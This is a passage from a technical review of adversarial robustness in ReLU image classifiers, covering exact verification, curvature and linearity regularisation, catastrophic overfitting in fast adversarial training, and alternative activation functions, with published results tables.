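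In a deep network, the solver's bounds on z may be loose, so it can count a unit as unstable even if the unit never switches within the budget. If the boundaries are further from the data, the solver can tolerate looser bounds and still prove that the unit is stable.

Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLU units. One had bound-based training and the other had adversarial training. With ε = 0.1, the results were:

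| | Bound-based | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly unstable units per image | 121 | 546 |
| Mean time per image | 3.5 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Error under PGD | 4.11% | 4.10% |
| Robust error from the solver | 4.38% | 4.21–7.21% |

PGD did equally well against both networks, even though one had 4.5 times as many possibly unstable units. The solver took almost 40 times as long on that network and still left some images undecided. So the number of nearby boundaries can greatly affect how long a proof takes, with little or no effect on how often an attack succeeds. The adversarially trained network could still be the weaker one, because its true error may be as high as 7.21%.

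The total number of units matters much less. Another bound-trained network had 48,064 units, of which only 312 were possibly unstable, and took 46 seconds per image.

Tjeng and colleagues suggested training networks to have more stable units. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) did this in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, while also making most of the weights zero. Sparse weights alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and greater ReLU stability made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster.

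MMR has a similar effect. For an MNIST network with ordinary training, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images, with a limit of two minutes per image, and left nearly all of them undecided. With MMR, it took 35 to 79 minutes and decided at least 99.3% of them. Croce and colleagues also compared MMR with Xiao and colleagues' published results for the same architecture. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, MMR with adversarial training had a provable error of 3.6%, compared with 5.7% for ReLU-stability training. On CIFAR-10 the two were almost equal, at 54.2% and 54.1%. The comparison is approximate because the MMR figures cover 1,000 test images and the ReLU-stability figures cover the full test set.

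### Certifying one region at a time

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that extends the d_B certificate beyond the starting region. GeoCert grows a ball around the input until the ball touches the decision boundary. The final radius is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

GeoCert keeps a list of region faces and pieces of decision boundary, sorted by their distance from the input. At each step it takes the nearest item. If that item is a face, GeoCert opens the region on the other side and adds that region's faces to the list. If it is a piece of decision boundary, the search ends. GeoCert can stop early and still give a valid lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because nothing closer than the current item can change the label.

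In the original worked example, the list starts with the face x₂ = 0.1 at distance 0.1, a piece of decision boundary at 0.2 and the face x₁ = 0.2 at 0.3. GeoCert takes the face at 0.1, searches the region beyond it and finds a piece of decision boundary at about 0.16. This is now the nearest item, so the search ends after two regions. With the second threshold at 0.25, the piece of decision boundary at 0.2 is nearest from the start, so the search ends after one region.

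Counting regions can make a function seem much harder to certify than it is. Replacing the second unit with a thousand copies, as in the fourth section, left the function almost unchanged, but GeoCert would have to open 1,001 regions instead of two to find the same nearest adversarial example. In high dimensions the count can grow much faster, because boundaries can cross one another inside the ball. Twenty flat boundaries can cut a ball in 20 or more dimensions into 2²⁰ regions, more than a million.

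For each new region, GeoCert must also solve a small optimisation problem for every face it can't rule out quickly. Jordan and colleagues reduce the number of regions GeoCert searches by using a limit on how fast the scores can change. If the network is very confident at a face, the decision boundary must be far beyond it, so GeoCert can leave that face until later.

Even so, GeoCert was slower than mixed-integer programming on networks trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. When computing exact Euclidean distances in a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, GeoCert took an average of 21.9 seconds per image and the mixed-integer solver took 5.8. The solver can rule out many combinations of unit states at once, whereas basic GeoCert must examine every region that the final ball touches. On the bound-trained network with 121 possibly unstable units, Tjeng and colleagues' solver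 explored an average of only 1.9 branches per image.

In a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer solver finished within five minutes per image, but GeoCert gave better lower bounds on the distance in that time. For one image, its bound was 2.25, compared with 2.0 from the solver.

### The limits of exact verification

Tjeng and colleagues also verified a much larger residual network with 107,496 ReLU units, trained on CIFAR-10 with the bound-based method. With a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. But the network misclassified 72.9% of unaltered images, and its robust error was between 77.3% and 77.6%. By contrast, the RobustBench networks from the previous section, which have not been verified this way, keep about 60% accuracy under attack at this budget.

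These verification results date from 2017 to 2019, so they don't show how large or accurate a network today's solvers can handle. But exact verification is still NP-hard, and in the worst case the known methods take time exponential in the number of unstable units. Training can avoid that worst case by keeping boundaries away from the data, but in most of these experiments it reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

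## Training that limits how much the slope changes

The maximum-margin regulariser treats every activation boundary the same, even if the slope barely changes there. Other training methods penalise only how far the function departs from a straight line within the perturbation budget, regardless of how many boundaries there are or where they lie. Splitting one unit into a thousand copies, as in the fourth section, therefore hardly affects this penalty.

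### Adversarial training makes networks more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. They found that the gradient of the loss around test images changed far more slowly after the extra training. The table gives accuracy under attack with a budget of 4/255.

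| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| With adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Recomputing the gradient makes a large difference against the normal network but little against the fine-tuned one, because the fine-tuned network's first gradient stays accurate for most of the way.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) varied the number of PGD steps used to generate training examples. With one or two steps, the loss near the training images was extremely nonlinear, and accuracy under their strongest attack was 0%. With four steps, the departure from linearity was about a hundred times smaller and accuracy was 45.9%. Using 16 steps raised accuracy only to 46.1%.

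### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to know whether this linearity causes robustness or merely accompanies it, so they penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds to the training loss a multiple of

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here ℓ is the loss, z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and h is the distance between the two points. In a ReLU network, the slope of the scores changes between the two points only if they are far enough apart to have activation boundaries between them.

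CURE checks only one direction per image because the loss bends sharply in only a few directions, and the gradient tends to point along them. In the normal network, the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

The theory behind CURE gives a bound on the size of the smallest successful attack, not on the worst-case loss. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the loss gradient at x, and ν the largest curvature. If the loss is quadratic near x, the smallest successful attack has a Euclidean length of at least

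(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With c = 1, gradient norm ‖g‖ = 1 and almost no curvature, this distance is 1. Raising the curvature ν to 4 halves the distance, but so does doubling the gradient norm while the curvature stays near zero. Because the bound relies on a quadratic assumption, it gives no guarantee for a real network. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead limits the curvature over the whole input space, which gives a certified radius. This doesn't work for a ReLU network, whose curvature has no finite limit because its slope jumps.

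After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, the ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. In a larger network, WideResNet-28×10, accuracy was 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the larger network's accuracy with CURE only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD, so there was no clear sign of gradient masking. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CURE reached 28.4% under ten-step PGD at 12/255, compared with 33% for adversarial training.

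### Local linearity regularisation

Qin and colleagues penalise the largest departure from linearity anywhere in the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

For any permitted change δ, the triangle inequality then gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

The worst-case loss is therefore small if the network fits the original image, has a small loss gradient and is nearly linear. LLR trains the network on all three terms. It estimates γ with a few steps of gradient ascent, which can miss the true maximum, so it does not certify that the trained network is robust.

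The networks in this table are WideResNet-28-8 models trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with a budget of 8/255. All of them use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. The multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
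| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training did best against the weaker attack and LLR against the stronger one. A larger network trained with LLR reached 52.8% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack.

On 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy under a strong untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. It also trained five times as fast because it needed two gradient steps per image instead of 30. But at 16/255, LLR had 6.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 13 percentage points lower.

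### A linear network can still be fooled

If training removed every slope change within the budget, only the starting-slope term g₀·d would remain in the identity for output change. A maximum-norm attack would still succeed if the budget times ‖g₀‖₁ exceeded the score (see the sixth section).

A method would therefore have to both straighten the scores and keep the starting slope small relative to the score. LLR limits the starting slope explicitly through its gradient term. Removing that term lowered accuracy under the multi-targeted attack from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under the untargeted attack from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

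The linearity term works fairly well by itself because it applies to the loss, not to the scores. The usual classification loss curves upwards as the correct class loses its lead, even when the scores are perfectly linear. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 in a two-class network. If an attack lowers the lead by 0.5, the loss exceeds its linear prediction by 0.015. If a steeper network lets the same attack lower the lead by 4, the excess is 1.52, about a hundred times as much. A straight loss therefore requires a gentle score. Qin and colleagues make this precise:

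|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √((2/p) · (γ + error))

where p is the probability the network gives the correct class and the error comes from a quadratic approximation.

The CURE penalty is also larger for steeper networks, including when there are no boundaries to cross, because the loss gradient changes with the score even in a linear network, as the fifth section noted. The robustness that CURE and LLR produce therefore can't be credited to smaller slope changes alone.

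Both methods also favour a gentle slope, so their success does not necessarily contradict the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with FGSM needs much less computation than with PGD because it takes one gradient step per image. It can work well for many epochs and then fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM.

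At the same time, the network became strongly nonlinear within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

FGSM training allows this because it lowers the loss at only one altered copy of each image. A small network with one input shows how that can go wrong:

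f(x) = 2.4 − 8·ReLU(x + 0.25) + 16·ReLU(x − 0.1)

At x = 0, f is 0.4 and the slope is −8. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM moves x to 0.25, where f is 0.8, so the attack increases the correct answer's margin. In the identity, the starting slope contributes −2 and the crossing at x = 0.1 contributes +2.4. A smaller step to x = 0.08 gives f = −0.24, which changes the label without crossing a boundary between linear regions. The full FGSM step misses this adversarial example because the slope changes at x = 0.1.

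In real networks, the FGSM and PGD changes point in almost unrelated directions after the collapse, so a shorter FGSM step may not find the attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the nonlinearity to individual ReLUs in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained with a budget of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. On an unaltered image, most of its units were off, but small random noise switched nearly half of them on. If 1% of a single filter's units are on before the noise and half are on after it, with equal output weights, the cosine between the two gradients is at most √(0.01/0.5), or about 0.14. Setting the filter to zero raised the network's gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Activation boundaries close to the data therefore caused the nonlinearity in this small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find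 particular filters responsible in deep networks.

### Keeping gradients aligned

An earlier remedy was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this helps mainly by making the changes shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Ordinary FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well, reaching 45.4% accuracy under PGD compared with 45.6% for the random start. In both cases they stopped training before any collapse.

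Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds the penalty

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

where η is a random point within the budget. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so the penalty is zero for any linear two-class network, however steep. GradAlign therefore needs adversarial training alongside it to keep the slope small. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, averaged over five training runs without early stopping.

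| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + gradient-length penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM + CURE | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At 16/255, penalising the change in the gradient's direction worked better than penalising its length. But GradAlign made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, and it brought no gain where FGSM training didn't collapse, as on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that adding noise to the training images can replace the alignment penalty. Alignment may still matter, since training on noisy images may also keep the gradients stable.

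### Why the collapse happens

Recent papers report the same symptoms of the collapse but describe its cause in several ways. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, shortly before the collapse, a few FGSM changes lower the loss instead of raising it, as in the one-input example above. Penalising changes in these examples prevented the collapse.

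Other explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern in its training data. A backdoor would fit the 86.7% accuracy under FGSM, which is about as high as such networks reach on unaltered images. These explanations could all be true at once, since a network that recognises the FGSM pattern needs units that switch when the pattern appears.

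In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined why further training doesn't restore the lost robustness. Pan saved a ResNet-18's weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of past weights. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69–77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so minimizing that loss does little to push the weights back.

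In Pan's finer-grained measurements, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. This supports the idea that growing nonlinearity leads to the collapse, though both could result from the same drift in the weights. After the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network, which is a clear case of gradient masking.

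### Hiding attacks and causing them

Catastrophic overfitting shows that slope changes within the perturbation budget can make a defence fail and make gradient attacks miss adversarial examples. The crossing hypothesis is the separate claim that slope changes cause adversarial examples in ordinary networks.

The networks just before the collapse are evidence that adversarial examples don't require crossing region boundaries. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network had a gradient alignment of 0.95, yet FGSM cut its accuracy to 43.5%, and PGD cut it only slightly further, to 40.1%. A single step along the starting gradient was therefore enough to find most of the remaining adversarial examples.

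Normally trained networks are less linear. FGSM at 4/255 fooled Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' network on about 60% of the images it had classified correctly, while PGD fooled it on nearly all of them. Fooling it on the other 40% or so required recomputing the gradient, so slope changes probably matter there. Crossing boundaries between linear regions may also have contributed to some of the successful FGSM attacks.

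Even the collapse doesn't prove that crossings create the new adversarial examples. In the four-filter network, the noisy filter's weights and output weights both grew, which makes the function steeper and less linear. To help separate the two effects, one could take the measurement proposed in the fifth section, the share of the score change that comes from crossings, before and after a collapse.

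### Against current adversarial training

AutoAttack appeared in 2020, after CURE and LLR. At 8/255, it lowered the accuracy of GradAlign networks from 47.6% to 44.5%, and that of networks trained by FGSM with a random start from 45.1% to 42.8%. The similar drops suggest that GradAlign's advantage was not due to gradient masking.

Pan compares newer methods on the same small networks. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Each run's score comes from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so a method can score well above zero even if training later collapses.

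| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Multi-step PGD + weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

GradAlign is still competitive but no longer the best of the fast methods. The results of ELLE, a local linearity penalty from 2024, varied by about 25 percentage points between runs on CIFAR-10, so penalising nonlinearity doesn't reliably prevent failure.

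Pan's method penalises the difference between the scores for the original and the attacked image. That difference reflects both the starting slope and any boundary crossings. When validation accuracy under PGD drops sharply, the method also resets the network to its averaged weights. None of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%.

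The strongest networks overall are much larger. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench at this budget. The top score in an undated copy of the leaderboard, in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, is 71.07% under AutoAttack. That network was trained with 50 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a newer and larger network in first place, so the record is probably higher now. The best LLR network's 52.8%, measured under a different attack, is much lower, but the gap reflects extra data and larger networks as well as the training method. No comparable experiment has used LLR or CURE to train a network that large on that much data.

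## Activation functions and architectures that alter the regions

A designer can replace a network's ReLUs instead of training the network to move its boundaries or flatten its slopes. Some replacements add boundaries, some remove or blur them, and some keep them but limit how steep the function can be. Comparing these designs is another way to test whether the number of boundaries affects a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples.

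### Tent activations

A ReLU's output keeps growing as its input grows, so an attacker can push a unit far beyond any value it produced in training. Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, suspected that this makes networks vulnerable. They replaced the ReLU with a tent:

tent(z) = max(0, δ − |z|)

The output of a tent activation peaks at input z = 0 and is zero whenever z is further than δ from zero. Training sets the width δ, and weight decay on δ keeps the tents narrow.

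A tent is also a sum of three ReLUs:

tent(z) = ReLU(z + δ) − 2·ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − δ)

Each unit in a tent network therefore has three activation boundaries instead of one. Rozsa and Boult reported that tent networks averaged 91.8% accuracy on MNIST under six attacks, compared with 76.8% for adversarial training. This result counts against the idea that extra boundaries make networks easier to fool. In the table below, BIM is PGD started from the original image.

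| Attack on MNIST | Size limit (L∞) | Adversarial training | Tents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.3 | 96.1% | 87.6% |
| BIM | 0.3 | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| PGD | 0.3 | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0.3 | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | None | 85.2% | 95.8% |
| DeepFool | None | 2.1% | 92.9% |

The tent network's lead in average accuracy comes entirely from DeepFool. Without that attack, the averages are 91.8% for adversarial training and 91.6% for tents. DeepFool also has no limit here on how much it can change an image, and such an attack should be able to fool any classifier, for example by turning a 3 into a 7. The tent network's 92.9% accuracy therefore means that DeepFool's search failed on that network, whereas it worked on the adversarially trained one, which scored 2.1%.

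Averaging results over attacks makes a defence look more robust each time an attack fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends using the most successful attack for each image, so that an image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails.

Two other results suggest gradient masking. FGSM examples computed on a separate ReLU network cut the tent network's accuracy to 73.9%, but FGSM with full access to the tent network cut it only to 87.6%. An attacker with full access could also use the examples from the ReLU network, so the 87.6% figure overstates the tent network's robustness. PGD was also slightly weaker than FGSM, although it takes many more steps.

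The CIFAR-10 results look even less plausible. A wide residual network with tent activations classified 85.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 84.6% under PGD with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The RobustBench network in the previous section classified only 71.07% correctly under AutoAttack.

Narrow tents would mask gradients because a unit's slope is zero when its input is outside the tent. If a unit's inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and δ is 0.1, the slope is zero about 92% of the time. Without weight decay on δ, PGD cut the MNIST network's accuracy to 2.4%, so tents protected the network only when they were narrow.

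Narrow tents also leave less room to push units to extreme values, and Rozsa and Boult showed that PGD moved the inputs to the last two activation layers less in the tent network than in the ReLU network. But PGD would also move them less if its gradients were poor. All six attacks follow gradients, so running Square, AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, on these networks would help separate the two explanations.

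### Packing the input space with jumps

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) designed networks to defeat gradient attacks, aiming to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, where k is a fixed fraction γ of the layer's units.

A ReLU's output is zero when it switches, so the network's output changes continuously. A k-winners layer switches one unit off and another on when their values tie, and the tied value may be well above zero. If the layer's values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the layer keeps the top 10% of them (γ = 0.1), the tie occurs at about 1.28. The next layer's inputs then jump by about 1.28 times the difference between the two units' outgoing weights. With γ = 0.5, the tie occurs near zero, so the jumps almost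 vanish.

The identity from the first section needs an extra term for these networks:

f(x + d) − f(x) = Σₖ (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ) gₖ·d + Σₖ Jₖ

where Jₖ is the jump at the k-th crossing. Here, unlike in a ReLU network, crossing a boundary changes the output by itself.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng also proved that the jumps are dense. In a wide enough layer with random weights, any change to the input's direction above a chosen size very probably alters which units win. The wider the layer, the smaller that size can be. They argue that such networks can still learn because different training images tend to activate different units, so training can adjust the output for one image without much affecting the others.

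With γ = 0.1 and a perturbation budget of 0.031, the k-winners version of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 did better than the ReLU version under every kind of training tested. Its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks was 13.1% with normal training and 50.7% with adversarial training, compared with 0.0% and 43.6% for the ReLU version.

### How averaging defeated the defence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including k-winners-take-all, and broke all of them. They first ran PGD on the k-winners networks for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

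They then plotted the score along a random direction and saw a series of roughly flat plateaus separated by jumps, all within changes of 0.1% of the input range. The gradient describes only the plateau the input is on, so it is useless for choosing a longer step.

A staircase shows how an attacker can get round this. Let ⌊·⌋ mean rounding down, and take

f(x) = 1 − ⌊100x⌋/20

The slope of f is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist, so PGD can't move. But f falls by 0.05 at every multiple of 0.01 and reaches zero at x = 0.2. An attacker who compares f at points 0.1 apart measures a slope of −5 and can follow it to the decision boundary.

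Tramèr and colleagues used a similar method on the k-winners networks. They estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, took a step, and repeated this 100 times. Accuracy fell to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Adding k-winners layers appears to have removed the protection that adversarial training gives a ReLU network. Adversarial training works only if its attack finds adversarial examples for the network to learn from, and the jumps in the k-winners layers' output also kept the training attack from finding them.

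Xiao, Zhong and Zheng tested for gradient masking by attacking their network with adversarial examples transferred from other networks. These worked less well than direct gradient attacks, which they took as a sign that the network's robustness was not merely due to masking. But Tramèr and colleagues note that transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture can be very different internally. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the original transfer test as weak and not adaptive.

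The result is weaker evidence for the crossing hypothesis than it appears. These networks have a great many boundaries, each with a jump, and they proved extremely vulnerable. But the successful attack averaged over the jumps and followed the function's overall trend. It exploited something closer to a slope, measured over a larger distance, than to any particular set of crossings.

In some winner-takes-all networks, the winning units are selected at random. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021) combines this with adversarial training and reports that, under AutoAttack, it improves on earlier defences by about 16.72%. Its tests include a version of AutoAttack that repeats the gradient calculation 20 times to average out the randomness. This check is sensible but may not be enough, since breaking the k-winners networks took 20,000 samples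 per step and an attack designed for them.

### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, removed boundaries between linear regions by replacing up to 80% of a network's ReLUs with linear functions az + b. They started with networks trained by FGSM with GradAlign. After the replacement, further training adjusts each replaced unit's own a and b along with the network's weights.

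The method replaced units that were often unstable but seemed unimportant with linear units, which never switch and so are always stable. It ranked units by the number of images for which they were unstable, meaning that they might switch within the perturbation budget. It also ranked them by importance, estimated from the size of the gradient at each unit's output.

The table shows the effect of replacing half the units. The budget is 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for the others. PGD ran for 100 steps with 100 restarts, and the verified figures cover the first 1,000 test images.

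| Network | Unstable units | Verified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 31.3% → 5.9% | 0.1% → 82.3% | 97.1% → 92.7% | 99.3% → 98.7% |
| SVHN, 7 layers | 10.8% → 3.1% | 16.7% → 57.8% | 75.7% → 63.9% | 89.7% → 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 15.9% → 5.4% | 37.4% → 50.4% | 62.2% → 58.8% | 80.0% → 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 17.8% → 4.3% | 1.3% → 39.1% | 68.1% → 47.7% | 84.9% → 62.2% |

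Verification became much easier, but accuracy under PGD fell in every network, partly because the networks also became less accurate on unaltered images. Among images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the share that PGD caused it to misclassify rose from 2% to 6% on MNIST, from 16% to 19% on SVHN and from 20% to 23% in the larger CIFAR-10 network, but fell from 22% to 21% in the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

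Chen and colleagues removed roughly two thirds or more of the unstable units, and three of the four networks became slightly easier to attack. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that a network with fewer boundaries near its data is harder to fool. But PGD could have missed adversarial examples in the original networks, so they may have been less robust than they appeared. The further training also changed the slopes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries.

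The worked example from the first section shows why grafting can reduce accuracy. Replacing its second unit, ReLU(x₂ − 0.1), with the straight line 0.2(x₂ − 0.1) increases the smallest maximum-norm attack at (0.5, 0) from 0.125 to about 0.16. But it also changes the score of the input (0.2, 0.4) from −0.8 to 0.64, which gives that input the wrong label. The ReLU's kink let the function be flat near one input and steep near the other, which a straight line can't do.

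On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, grafting took 1.13 hours, compared with 16.26 for training designed for verification, and gave verified accuracy 2.85 percentage points higher and accuracy on unaltered images 16 points higher. Replacing as many as 80% of that network's units brought verified accuracy back down to 44.4%.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Smooth activations remove the sharp boundaries but keep the units nonlinear. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a one-step attack, then tested them with 200 steps of PGD at 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 33.0% with ReLU and 42.3% with swish, z·sigmoid(z). Accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly, from 68.8% to 69.7%.

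Xie and colleagues suspected that ReLUs were harming training because their slope changes abruptly. They tested this by keeping ReLU in the network but using the slope of a smooth function when computing gradients during training. The smooth function was a sharp form of softplus:

(1/α)·log(1 + exp(αz)), with α = 10

Its slope is sigmoid(αz), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The networks in the first four rows below still use ReLU when they classify an image, so they still have activation boundaries.

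| Where training uses softplus | Unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients for the training attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Gradients for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| In the network itself | Almost the same | 38.7% |

Training with smoother gradients produced 3.9 of the 5.7 percentage points gained from softplus, even though the trained network still had sharp boundaries. Most of the benefit therefore came from better training rather than from removing the boundaries.

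The worked example shows how a smooth gradient helps the training attack. In the first section, FGSM with a budget of 0.15 failed at (0.5, 0) because the second unit was off. With softplus's slope, that unit passes back 27% of its gradient, so FGSM also raises x₂ and finds the adversarial example on the far side of the boundary.

Switching a one-step attack to the smooth gradient lowered a normally trained ReLU network's accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9%, and an adversarially trained one's from 48.7% to 48.0%. ReLUs in trained networks therefore mask gradients slightly, and much less than k-winners layers do.

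### How sharp the bend should be

A more recent comparison that does use AutoAttack gives less support to smoothness in general. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a recent form of adversarial training and tested them at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
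|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Tuned swish | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |

Swish, the best activation in Xie and colleagues' experiments, did worse than ReLU here. The two studies used different datasets and training methods. Xie and colleagues trained with a single-step attack, which may benefit more from smooth gradients.

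The tuned activation is z·sigmoid(αz), and its largest second derivative is α/2. Yu and colleagues found the highest robustness when this value was between 4 and 10. At 7, the middle of that range, the sigmoid goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as z rises by about 0.31, while GELU's gate needs a rise of about 2.6. The most robust activation is therefore much closer to a ReLU than GELU is.

Yu and colleagues ran each setting once and compared the best settings from a large search with single runs of the standard activations, which may exaggerate the advantage. But two other tuned functions also reached about 54.5%, so the advantage probably isn't all due to chance.

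They suggest that too little curvature makes the network nearly linear and limits what it can learn, but this can't be literally true. Since

z·sigmoid(αz) = (1/α)·(αz)·sigmoid(αz)

multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α gives ordinary swish exactly the same effect. The choice of α doesn't restrict the functions the network can compute, but it does change which ones training tends to find. This fits their other explanation, that a moderate bend makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. They found this sensitivity was lowest in the same range of 4 to 10, though they measured it in networks with normal training.

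### Softening a network after training

*Curvature Tuning* (2025) changes the activations of a trained network without changing its weights. A single parameter controls how sharply the activations bend. The paper reports that this improves generalisation and robustness. The method works with networks that use ReLU, swish or softplus, but not with some large models, such as Llama 3, that use other activations.

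An early version, recorded in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026), replaced each ReLU with

z·sigmoid(βz/(1 − β))

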